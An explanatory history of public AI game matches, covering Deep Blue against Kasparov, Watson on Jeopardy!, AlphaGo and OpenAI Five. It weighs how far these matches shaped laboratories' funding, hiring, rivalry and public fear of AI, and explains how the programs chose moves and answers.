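# How public game matches shaped AI laboratories' strategy, hiring and the early debate about AI risk

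## What the matches were and how their effects can be traced

Between 1996 and 2019, three organisations pitted programs they had built against some of the world's best human players in public. IBM, the American computer company, had its programs play chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had its programs play the board game Go and StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game for the computer. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others set up as a nonprofit in December 2015, had its programs play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. These were all *public matches*, meaning contests between a program and leading human players that the organiser, usually the laboratory that built the program, announces in advance or shows to an audience.

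Games suit AI research because they have fixed rules and a clear winner. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* compares them to the fruit flies used in genetics. A researcher who changes a program can run a thousand games overnight and see whether the change helped. This is a good reason to test programs on games in private, but it does not explain why laboratories also held matches in front of cameras, in a television studio and a Seoul hotel.

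The laboratories also had other audiences in mind for the matches, including customers. Eric Brown of IBM told PBS that the *Jeopardy!* contest was a "very public, accessible and understandable" demonstration of a computer handling ordinary language. The Los Angeles Times, in *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011), called the win a publicity coup and noted that IBM hoped to sell the technology to hospitals and call centres. The media historians Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that games let companies show off striking abilities in a setting where the machine harmed nobody. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, describes the mixture of story, game and spectacle as a way of promoting products.

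OpenAI wanted recruits, and in February 2016 Musk, then its co-chair, emailed colleagues that the laboratory needed a result within six to nine months that was significant enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with him. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the post announcing the laboratory's first Dota victory, ended by inviting readers to apply for a job.

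### The matches, 1996 to 2019

The scores below are undisputed, and most come from the builders' own accounts. Information Today's *IBM’s Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (2011) gives the broadcast dates for *Jeopardy!*, and Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* gives the dates of the Seoul match. Two rows record private contests, included because the laboratory published the results and a public match followed.

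| Date | Game | Program and owner | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Chess | Deep Blue, IBM | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Kasparov won 4–2 |
| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue, IBM | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5 |
| 14–16 February 2011 | *Jeopardy!* | Watson, IBM | Ken Jennings, Brad Rutter | Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 |
| October 2015 (private) | Go | AlphaGo, DeepMind | Fan Hui, European champion | AlphaGo won 5–0 |
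| 9–15 March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo, DeepMind | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| May 2017 | Go | AlphaGo, DeepMind | Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player | AlphaGo won 3–0 |
| 11 August 2017 | Dota 2, one against one | OpenAI's bot | Dendi, former world champion | Bot won 2–0 |
| August 2018 | Dota 2, five against five | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | Humans won both games |
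| December 2018 (private) | StarCraft II | AlphaStar, DeepMind | TLO; MaNa | AlphaStar won 5–0 and 5–0 |
| January 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar, DeepMind | MaNa | MaNa won a single exhibition game |
| 13 April 2019 | Dota 2, five against five | OpenAI Five | OG, world champions | OpenAI Five won 2–0 |

The systems' defeats matter as much as their wins in this history. OpenAI (2019) pointed out that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had both beaten good professionals in private and then lost when they played live.

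### How the programs chose their moves

*Tree search* means choosing a move by exploring possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that examines every move and every reply faces 1,225 positions after one move by each side and about 1.8 billion after three. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, so searching three moves by each side would take it about nine seconds, and searching four would take more than three hours. In practice, chess programs search deeper by abandoning lines of play that look hopeless.

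This approach fails much sooner in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need two weeks to search three moves by each side. Scoring a position is also harder. A chess program can get a rough estimate by counting the pieces each side has left, but Go stones are all alike, and their worth depends on the pattern they form.

DeepMind dealt with both difficulties by adding neural networks to the search. A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which it learns from examples or experience. For example, if a network is shown a position from an expert's game and gives the expert's actual move a probability of 5%, the training procedure shifts all the numbers slightly to raise that probability, then repeats this over thousands of games. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a policy network, which picks out promising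 moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. These networks let the search ignore most of the 250 moves and stop early on the rest.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by rewarding or penalizing it for the results of its actions. OpenAI's Dota program received a reward for winning and smaller rewards for things that tend to precede winning, such as gathering resources. If one of its characters charged in alone and died, the penalty made the program less likely to make that choice in similar situations.

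A program trained this way needs an opponent, and a human one is too slow. In *self-play* it improves by playing copies of itself, which are always about as strong as it is. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an example from two days before the match against Dendi. The newest version of the bot had started losing a lot of health at the beginning of each game. The engineers considered going back to an older version, until they noticed that the lost health drew the opposing copy into reckless attacks. After more games, the copies had learned not to respond that way.

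All that practice uses *compute*, the computing power needed to train or run a program, and compute was the main cost of the later matches. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota in ten months. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) put the total compute at roughly 770 petaflop/s-days, the work a machine doing a million billion operations a second would do in 770 days. At 11.38 billion operations a second, Deep Blue would have needed about 185,000 years to do the same work.

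Real-time video games are hard for different reasons than chess and Go. In both board games, players take turns and see the whole board, and a game lasts about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. In a game of Dota, OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in real time, choosing each time among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, with most of the map hidden. It also had to play as a team of five characters, each controlled by its own copy of the same network. StarCraft II has one player per side but many more options, with about 10<sup>26</sup> legal actions at every step according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). The difficulty in *Jeopardy!* was instead the everyday English of the clues.

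The laboratories simplified the video games. OpenAI Five could play 17 of Dota's 117 characters, and AlphaStar trained as one of StarCraft's three races, on one map.

### Four effects a match might have

Accounts of the matches credit them with four kinds of effect. The first is on funding, when a parent company, an outside investor or a government puts more money into AI because of a match. The second is on hiring, when researchers join a particular laboratory, or enter the field, because of what they saw. The third is rivalry between laboratories, when one changes its plans because another has won or looks likely to. The fourth is fear of AI, which includes the public's worries about lost jobs and lost control and the more technical worries of people who study AI risk.

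All four are older than Deep Blue. In 1956 IBM showed a checkers program by its engineer Arthur Samuel on television, and the company's president predicted that the share price would rise fifteen points. It did, according to an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. In 1962 the program won a game against a man whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players, and the news set off talk of computers overtaking humanity. The man was a strong local player who had not yet won his state's championship.

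### Why it is hard to credit a match

The share price story is typical of the evidence and its weaknesses. IBM's shares rose after the checkers broadcast, but in 1956 the company was also selling computers into a fast-growing market, which gave investors good reason to buy the shares even if they had not seen the broadcast. The computer market is a *confounder*, meaning another cause, present at the same time, that could explain an effect credited to a match.

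The effects of a public match are especially hard to isolate because the laboratory picks the date. In the two days before its match against Dendi, OpenAI's bot beat the professional Arteezy 10–0 and Sumail, whom OpenAI considered the best one-against-one player, 6–0. DeepMind had already beaten Fan Hui 5–0 when its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told a conference that the coming match with Lee Sedol was "our Deep Blue moment", according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. A laboratory that stages a match is usually winning already and has been spending heavily for some time, so its spending and staff would probably have grown even without the match.

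OpenAI's emails show how hard it can be to separate a match's effects from plans already under way. On 12 July 2017, a month before the Dendi match, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever sent Musk a plan to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips that train neural networks) to 5,000, and from 55 staff to 200, by January 2020, so the match cannot be the origin of that growth. Yet on the night of the victory Musk wrote to his colleagues that it was time for OpenAI's next step and that "This is the triggering event." Both documents can be taken at face value. A match may determine when people act on a decision they have been moving towards for months, which is a real effect, though smaller than causing the decision.

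Pay makes it harder to trace the matches' effect on hiring. In December 2015, three months before the Seoul match, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's whole staff, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk agreed, according to The Verge Today (2024). The two laboratories were therefore already bidding for the same people, so a researcher who moved in late 2016 might have been motivated by AlphaGo or by the salary.

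Lost matches help somewhat in tracing these effects. After OpenAI Five lost both its games in August 2018, OpenAI kept training it until it had used eight times as much compute, so the further training clearly did not depend on winning. Timing also helps, because a match's result cannot have influenced a plan made before it, though expectations about the result may have.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

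Private documents written at the time come first, because the writers were making decisions and mostly did not expect the public to read them. Many of those about OpenAI came out through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, which went to trial in 2026. They need to be read with care. OpenAI chose which emails to publish in 2024, in answer to a filing by Musk, and blacked out parts of them. Some were also written to raise money, such as the plan Sutskever sent Musk in July 2017, which forecast that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years. This is common enough in the field. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 specialists in Britain, many of whom admitted to making slightly exaggerated promises to secure funds. Private messages can also date from long after the events they describe.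 Fortune (2026) quotes a text of February 2023 in which Altman told Musk that OpenAI would not have happened without him. Altman wrote it seven years after the founding, while asking Musk to stop attacking the company.

Press reports from the time rank next. They show what outsiders knew and when, and they were written before anyone could revise the account. But reporters got much of their material from the laboratories and made some factual errors. Medill's report, for example, dated the Fan Hui match to January 2016, three months after it was played.

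Measured data, such as share prices, staff numbers and opinion polls, are the third-best evidence of cause, because a figure that rises after a match may have risen for other reasons. They are the best evidence of the size of a change. The case for an effect is about as strong as it can be when a private document shows the motive and measured data show the scale.

Recollections by people with an interest in the story come last, though they are the most quotable. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the Lee Sedol match the one "that sparked the modern AI revolution". He may be right, but he runs the company that won it. Testimony at the 2026 trial, though given under oath, has the same weakness, because the witnesses were describing events from nearly a decade earlier in a case whose outcome mattered to them. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, warned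 in 1983 that a participant's account of the field is "at least tinged with bias". Bory and colleagues cite this remark against the early histories, which computer scientists mostly wrote.

Samuel's checkers program shows how inaccurate such stories can become. In 1966 it lost all eight games it played against the two contenders for the world championship. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's science funding council why it had rejected his proposal for AI research on checkers, and the official asked whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game thirty years earlier.

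## Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1996 and 1997

### From a student project to an IBM programme

Deep Blue grew out of a calculation of how fast a computer would have to be to match the world chess champion. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs had built Belle, a machine designed only to play chess. It examined about 160,000 positions a second and played like an American national master, about 800 rating points below the world champion. By playing versions of Belle against each other at different search depths, Thompson found that each extra *ply* (one move by one side) added about 200 points, so four more plies would close the gap. Each ply makes the search about six times longer, so a machine would have to be about 1,300 times faster to search four more in the same time.

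Feng-hsiung Hsu read about this experiment as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, where he had come from Taiwan to study chip design. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he recalled that he and his friends liked the idea of a Belle a thousand times faster but doubted that it would beat the champion. Another team at the university was building a chess machine out of 64 chips, one for each square of the board. In 1985 Hsu worked out how to fit the part that generates moves onto a single chip. He used his chip in ChipTest, which won the North American computer championship in 1987, and then in Deep Thought, for which his supervisor found about $5,000. Deep Thought became the first program to beat a grandmaster.

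IBM Research hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989. Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in a two-game match that year, and the team spent the next seven years preparing for another attempt. IBM paid for the work to promote its image as a leader in computer technology, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team*. But the idea for the 1996 match came from outside the company. Hsu (1995) wrote in a newsgroup post, *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, that IBM had accepted an invitation from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society planning its 50th anniversary.

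The 1996 match took place in Philadelphia for a prize fund of $500,000. Deep Blue won the first game, making Kasparov the first reigning world champion to lose to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov studied the game, found weaknesses in the program, and won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. Early in the fifth game he offered a draw, but IBM's team refused and Deep Blue lost. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the programmer Joe Hoane called that refusal the only human error.

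### How the 1997 machine worked

The 1997 machine was an RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer IBM also sold to businesses, with 32 processors and 512 chess chips designed by Hsu. The general-purpose processors made the system flexible, while the chips did the repetitive work of the search, generating moves and scoring positions. It examined 200 million positions a second, twice the 1996 speed, or about 36 billion in the three minutes it normally spent on a move.

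The team thought the other half of the work, on the *evaluation function*, mattered more. This formula added up points for features of each position where Deep Blue's search stopped, to give the position a score. Hsu remembered it as having something like 3,000 terms. The chips contained the whole function, but software could change how much each term counted, so the team could keep tuning it after the chips were made.

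The grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined full-time in August 1996 to find out what Deep Blue's evaluation function lacked. He played the machine every day, taking back moves and trying others until he found a position it handled badly. The New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes one of his discoveries. A rook moves in straight lines, so it's strongest on an open file, a column with no pawns. Deep Blue exchanged pawns to open a file as soon as it could. Benjamin explained that a strong player often puts the rook on the file first and delays the exchange, so that the opponent has to guard against it on every move. The team then changed the function to award points for a rook on a file that the machine could open later.

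Three more grandmasters helped with the openings in the last two months. The team also tried to adapt a program that finds similarities between genetic sequences, hoping that Deep Blue could recognise positions resembling those in past grandmaster games. They gave up because a difference of one square can completely change a position. In February 1997 a bug in the new chips made the machine register a queen that wasn't on the board, and fixing it took two weeks.

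Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list the chips, the parallel hardware, the evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and "search extensions", which follow some lines of play deeper than others, among the causes of Deep Blue's win. The win therefore depended on much more than speed, though people, rather than the machine, did nearly all the learning.

### The rematch and the accusation

IBM held the second match from 3 to 11 May 1997 on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office building, and up to 500 people watched on screens in an auditorium downstairs. The prize fund was $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, and he won the first game comfortably.

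Game 2 changed the match. Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a file that it kept closed, as Benjamin had taught it to do. Kasparov defended throughout and resigned. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw. His team told him at lunch the next day, after waiting until he had drunk a glass of wine.

After the third game, Kasparov suggested that human players might have chosen some of the machine's moves. He was puzzled that Deep Blue had passed up an immediate gain in material for a quiet bishop move that, in his view, only the world's best players would find, yet later in the same game had missed a draw he called easy. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) offers an explanation for both. The machine spent about fifteen minutes on the bishop move, five times its normal allowance, and could search deep enough to see everything it needed. The draw lay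 a few plies beyond its search depth. Kasparov's own computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, also found evidence against the suggestion. Fritz, a commercial program running on hardware about a thousand times less powerful, chose the same move as Deep Blue about 80% of the time within a minute or so. Given six to eight hours, it matched nearly all the rest, leaving perhaps 1% that it never found.

Kasparov had better grounds for complaining about the arrangements. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he wrote that the IBM team was "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor". He had asked for printouts of the machine's calculations, the best evidence of whether anyone had interfered, and about two weeks after the match he still did not have the full set. Schaeffer and Plaat accept that IBM, as both sponsor and opponent, was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial. But they don't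 doubt the officials' integrity, and point out that the arrangement hadn't bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

They also point out that a human challenger had to qualify by beating other leading players, whereas IBM "bought the right to play Kasparov". This point matters more for what the result proved, because the match showed only that Deep Blue could compete with one man over six games, and they thought Kasparov had played the better chess.

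The next three games were drawn. In the sixth, Kasparov played an opening he rarely used and allowed Deep Blue to give up a knight for a pawn and attack his king. A knight is usually counted as three pawns, so the machine was two pawns down. Its evaluation function valued the attack at about three pawns, which put it one pawn ahead overall. The team had raised the weight the function gave to king safety shortly before the match. According to Hsu, other programs of the time undervalued the attack and lost from the same position. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, in less than an hour.

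### What IBM gained

IBM estimated that the 1996 match brought it more than $250 million in free publicity, and the 1997 match $500 million. The second match cost about $5 million to stage, according to Shenoy in *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer*, so IBM's estimate of the publicity was a hundred times the cost of the event. That cost excludes eight years of salaries and hardware, though IBM got $700,000 back as the winner.

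There is some reason to doubt these estimates. Figures for free publicity usually value press coverage at what the same space would cost as advertising, so an article about the cheating accusation can count for as much as one praising the machine. Keene's *Blue funk* (1997) gives an outside estimate of $200 million, less than half of IBM's. The website figures differ even more, with Keene reporting 22 million hits in the final hour and Shenoy a million a day.

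IBM clearly wanted the attention. It hired a New York public relations agency, TSI, whose press conference before the match drew 120 journalists. Over 300 eventually had accreditation for a press room built for 90, and TSI had three people reviewing press cuttings full-time. In PR News' *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?*, the agency's Michelle Sawatka said that IBM staged the match mainly because it expected to generate that much interest. She was promoting her own services, but she was speaking within days of the match and had no obvious reason to play down the science.

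Three years later, a polling company asked 1,200 Americans about Deep Blue as if it were a celebrity, and about half knew of it. Among internet users, 45% had heard of Deep Blue and 14% of Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, according to an IBM announcement carried by HPCwire. The match clearly made the computer famous, but that doesn't show that it increased sales.

### Did the match raise IBM's share price?

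After the last game, someone left a note in the press room that read "Buy IBM Monday morning!" Schaeffer and Plaat record that IBM's shares rose by more than $4 after game 2 and by more than $10 over the match, to a new high. According to EBSCO's later reference article *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, the match added billions to the company's value.

IBM's shares did rise, but they had been climbing for years. They had fallen to $41 in August 1993, after the company lost nearly $16 billion in three years, then recovered as IBM cut costs under a new chief executive, Louis Gerstner. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Approves First Stock Split in 18 Years*, they had risen 70% in the six months before January 1997, when the board approved the split. The split would turn each share into two worth half as much, leaving the company's value unchanged. But investors tend to read a split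 as a sign of confidence, and the shares rose $5 on the day of the announcement. IBM was also spending $3.5 billion to buy back its own shares, which supports the price by adding a large buyer to the market.

IBM's stock split took effect in the middle of the match. The US Chess Federation gives the dates of the games, but comparing them with the trading days does little to separate the split's effect on the share price from the match's.

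| Date, May 1997 | Event | First full trading day afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 3 | Kasparov wins game 1 | Monday 5 |
| Sunday 4 | Deep Blue wins game 2 | Monday 5 |
| Tuesday 6 | Game 3 drawn | Wednesday 7 |
| Wednesday 7 | Game 4 drawn | Thursday 8 |
| Friday 9 | Record date, which fixes who receives the extra shares | Monday 12 |
| Saturday 10 | Game 5 drawn | Monday 12 |
| Sunday 11 | Deep Blue wins game 6 and the match | Monday 12 |

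Economists would test the claim with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement they would have expected without it. They first use several months of earlier prices to estimate how IBM's shares normally move with the market. The part left over is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = IBM's actual return − (α + β × the market's return)

Here β is how strongly IBM's shares follow the market, and α is their average return when the market is flat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0 and β is 1.1, and that on Monday 12 May the market rose 2% and IBM 3%. The market would account for 2.2 percentage points of IBM's rise, leaving an abnormal return of 0.8%. If IBM's shares usually differed from the prediction by 1.5% a day, 0.8% would be indistinguishable from noise. A careful study would also compare IBM with other computer makers and look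 for other IBM news on 5 and 12 May. The study would be easier than usual because most experts had expected Kasparov to win, so investors can't have allowed for the result in advance.

Nobody seems to have published such a study, but IBM's *1997 annual report* allows a rough check of scale. It gives an average of 983 million shares for the year, counted after the split, or about 490 million pre-split shares. A rise of $10 per pre-split share adds about $4.9 billion to the company's value, which is ten times IBM's own estimate of the publicity and about four-fifths of its 1997 profit. Investors might have reasoned that a company able to beat Kasparov would also build better business computers, which could be worth more than the advertising, but they would still have had to value one chess match at most of a year's profit.

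On 14 May the Wall Street Journal's *Big Blue returns from the deep as IBM shares revisit '87 record* (1997) explained IBM's share price as the end of a long recovery from the company's near-collapse in the early 1990s. The same newspaper had called the match a publicity coup. Both judgements are probably right. The win may have raised the price on two Mondays in May, but the steady rise before the win explains the record much better.

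### The refused rematch

In his essay in *Time*, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games over twenty days that autumn, with the winner taking all the money. He also wanted an independent organiser and the records of ten earlier Deep Blue games. IBM's team was unenthusiastic from the start. Hoane said, "There are a lot of great chess players", and C. J. Tan, who managed the project, called the idea of another match a very interesting thought.

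In September IBM ended the project. A spokeswoman told Reuters that its scientists wanted to move on to other grand challenges, according to *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, a chess history page. Another official comment compared the win to climbing Everest. Kasparov replied that IBM was behaving like an investor who takes his profits and runs, and that this disproved its talk of a scientific experiment. Keene, who had bet that IBM would withdraw, thought many chess players would see the decision as cynical.

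IBM's incentives fit that reading. A second win would have made little news, and a loss would have cost IBM the claim to have beaten the world champion. Hsu made a similar point in 2005, saying that the press wasn't very interested in a settled result and that this made a new match less likely. He also put some of the blame on Kasparov. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) reports an open letter in which Hsu wrote that Kasparov had, in effect, backed down from his challenge. That episode came more than two years after IBM's refusal, so it can't explain the refusal.

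There are conflicting accounts of what happened to Deep Blue. Sawatka said in May 1997 that an unnamed buyer had paid more than $1 million for it, but IBM said in 2000 that it was at the company's research centre in Yorktown, New York. According to IBM's company history, it was retired to the Smithsonian museum.

Some of IBM's later business claims are better supported than others. In September 1997 the company announced a 58% faster version of the RS/6000 SP, and in 1999 it founded the Deep Computing Institute to apply large computers to scientific and business problems. IBM also credits Deep Blue with advances in financial modelling and drug development. Hsu claimed less, saying that the chess chip could only play chess, but that the general idea of combining an ordinary supercomputer with chips made for one calculation could apply to other specialised uses.

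According to EBSCO's article, sales of supercomputers boomed after the match. This is hard to reconcile with Gerstner's letter to shareholders in the annual report, where he named the RS/6000 as one of two server lines that needed particular attention. IBM's hardware revenue grew 4% that year, after adjusting for exchange rates. The RS/6000 line also included much smaller machines, so the SP may have sold well while the rest struggled. But Gerstner praised Deep Blue at some length in the letter and didn't mention extra sales.

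### The scientific complaint

Some longtime AI researchers thought that the match was the wrong kind of success. McCarthy (1997), one of the field's founders, granted in *AI as Sport*, a review in *Science*, that Deep Blue's win completed a 22-year engineering effort, but he objected to what computer chess had become. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI in 1965. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, in which case "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

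McCarthy named three human abilities that programs would need for problems harder than chess. People consider only a few promising moves. They recognise that a move is bad because a similar one failed in a similar position, whereas chess programs reject the same move millions of times. They also divide the board into parts, think about each, and then consider how the parts affect each other. He illustrated this last ability by imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32, which people could play almost as well as the normal game, while programs of that time could not search deeply enough to cope. Early chess programs had used the first two methods, but programmers dropped them because searching more positions won more games. McCarthy proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, such as one second a move on identical machines, so that better ideas would matter more than faster chips.

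McCarthy's complaint predated Kasparov's 1997 defeat. He had already proposed new forms of competition in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989). He wrote there that Go, with up to 361 possible moves, would force programs to choose between moves before examining them, as DeepMind's policy network did in 2016. He also thought that a Go program would have to divide the board into parts, but nobody had to build that into AlphaGo.

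The Deep Blue team conceded much of this. Hsu said that he had started out caring about speed, not intelligence, and that IBM took care during the match not to call the machine artificial intelligence. If there were a disaster in the building, he said, Kasparov and the engineers would run while Deep Blue kept computing. But he disputed that speed had been enough. After 1996 the team had concluded that the machine needed more chess knowledge, and that a deeper search made each piece of knowledge more valuable. Both sides have a point. Deep Blue did use chess knowledge, but grandmasters supplied it by hand, which is of little help with problems where no such experts exist.

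Others in the field thought the critics were too dismissive. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) criticized people who rushed to say that the win had no bearing on AI. He admitted that a year earlier he had told his students that computers were many years away from challenging the best humans. AAAI, the main American AI society, held a 1997 workshop called *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, which included the papers "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". Hsu recalled that the match audience booed his team, but that AI researchers gave it a standing ovation that July, when he, Hoane and Campbell received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for beating the world champion.

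No evidence has come to light that Deep Blue's win increased funding for AI research, at IBM or anywhere else. IBM's spending on research and development rose by $300 million in 1997, to $5.5 billion, but that covered everything from disk drives to copper wiring in chips, and the company moved the Deep Blue team on to other work. A story McCarthy told about the 1970s suggests why a chess victory might not increase research funding. He had explained to a manager at DARPA, the American military's research agency, how a student's chess program could help with recognising complex patterns in general. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support in his dissertation. McCarthy suspected that big companies now found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

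### Gerstner's reassurance

Much of the press had presented the match as humanity's defence against the machine, and *Newsweek* put it on the cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM was trying to sell computers to the people reading these stories, and Gerstner tried to reassure them. *IBM's Gerstner* (1997), Wake Forest University's account of his speech to that year's graduates, reports him saying that computers "will never replace the dreamers" and that no machine could replace the human spark. He said Deep Blue showed what sheer computing power could do, but that a computer able to process 200 million brush strokes a second would still never paint a Monet.

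In his letter to investors in the annual report, however, he wrote that Deep Blue had "redefined the way humanity understands its relationship to both machines and thinking itself", and that IBM was moving on to pharmaceuticals, financial modelling and weather forecasting.

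## Watson on Jeopardy, 2011, and the business IBM built on it

### Why IBM chose a quiz show

Deep Blue brought IBM enormous publicity but no product, according to *What Is I.B.M.'s Watson?* (Thompson, 2010), a New York Times Magazine article. By the mid-2000s, IBM's executives wanted another contest that would attract as much attention and also lead to a product. Businesses keep much of their knowledge in ordinary documents. A lawyer may need one precedent from thousands of cases, and a help-desk worker one line from a manual. A search engine only lists documents that might help, so IBM saw a market for *question answering*, in which a program reads the documents and returns the answer.

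The idea of using *Jeopardy!* came from Charles Lickel, a research manager. According to Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*, he was at dinner with colleagues in 2004 when the other diners left their meals to watch Ken Jennings, who was on his way to 74 straight wins. Paul Horn, the director of IBM Research, had been pressing Lickel for a new "grand challenge", according to Digital Tonto's *How IBM Is Building A Business Around Watson* (2016). Lickel's colleagues rejected the idea as too hard.

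David Ferrucci, the researcher who led the project, wrote that senior executives had "shopped" it around IBM for several years before he accepted (Ferrucci 2013). IBM therefore wanted a successor to Deep Blue well before it had a researcher willing to build one. The company, however, now credits Ferrucci with pitching the project to his bosses in 2006.

The doubters had good evidence. IBM's existing system was among the best in government-run tests, yet it got only 13% of 500 old *Jeopardy!* clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right less than half the time. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that the show's winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Jennings had answered 62% on average and got 92% of those right.

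Ferrucci argued that IBM's supercomputers would let him test ideas dozens of times faster than anyone else had. He also worried that another researcher would get there first, "and then bang, you are irrelevant". In 2007 his bosses gave him three to five years and a team of 15, which later grew to 25.

IBM still needed the agreement of Jeopardy's producers. The show's executive producer, Harry Friedman, told Thompson that he took the proposal seriously because of IBM's experience with Deep Blue. This was a benefit of the chess match that IBM's publicity estimates did not include.

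IBM would not disclose what Watson cost. CNNMoney (2010) published an estimate of $900 million to $1.8 billion by Richard Doherty, a consultant whose firm did some work for IBM. He assumed that the project took 5% to 10% of IBM's $6 billion annual research budget for three years. Even the lower figure is hard to believe, because it comes to $12 million a year for each of the 25 people on the team. Computing can't explain the difference. The team ran about 5,500 experiments averaging 2,000 processor-hours each, and those 11 million hours would cost about $1.1 million at ten cents an hour. If each person cost $400,000 a year, four years of work would add $40 million. The real total was probably in the tens of millions of dollars.

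### How Watson answered a clue

In *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue, and the first player to buzz in afterwards may respond. A correct response adds the clue's value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so a player needs to know when to stay silent.

Jeopardy clues were too varied for Watson to rely on looking up answers in a database. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 types of answer, from countries to chess manoeuvres, and the 200 most common types covered less than half the clues. Watson could look up the answer to fewer than 2% of clues. For the rest, it relied on tens of millions of stored documents, including encyclopedias, novels and news reports. It had no internet connection.

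One of the team's example clues was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson began by analysing the grammar. It looked for the *focus*, the part of the clue that the answer would replace, and for any word that showed what type of thing the answer was. Here the focus is "He", so the answer is probably a man.

Watson then searched its documents and collected several hundred candidate answers, mostly article titles and names from matching passages. The team tuned this search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for 85% of clues, because no later step could recover an answer the search had missed. A quick check reduced the list to about 100.

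Next, Watson put each candidate in place of the focus and searched again for supporting evidence. With "Nixon", it found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then assessed the evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, and another measured how much of the text matched in sequence. Both gave Ford almost the same score as Nixon, since the passage names both men. A program that compared grammar scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. When a clue described a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's top two candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and it ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

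Finally, Watson combined the scores into a *confidence*, its estimate of the probability that an answer was right. It learned how much weight to give each score from old clues with known answers. The whole process took two hours on one processor, but Watson divided the work among 2,880 processor cores and finished in about three seconds.

Watson used its confidence to decide whether to buzz. If a clue is worth $1,000 and a player's confidence is *c*, the average gain from answering is

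1,000*c* − 1,000(1 − *c*) = 1,000(2*c* − 1)

On a $1,000 clue, a player who buzzes gains money on average if their confidence in the answer is above 50%. But if they stay silent, an opponent may answer correctly and gain $1,000. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculated that a player facing two average contestants should buzz at a confidence of about 43% early in the game.

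### Toronto

Each game ends with a clue that every player must answer. In the first game against Jennings and Brad Rutter, the category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago (O'Hare and Midway). Both men got it right, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" The question marks showed its low confidence.

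Watson's confidence was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, according to Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project and is quoted in *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (Mind Matters, 2019). With confidence that low, it would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue. IBM had set up a group, nicknamed the "dumb team", to steer it away from embarrassing answers.

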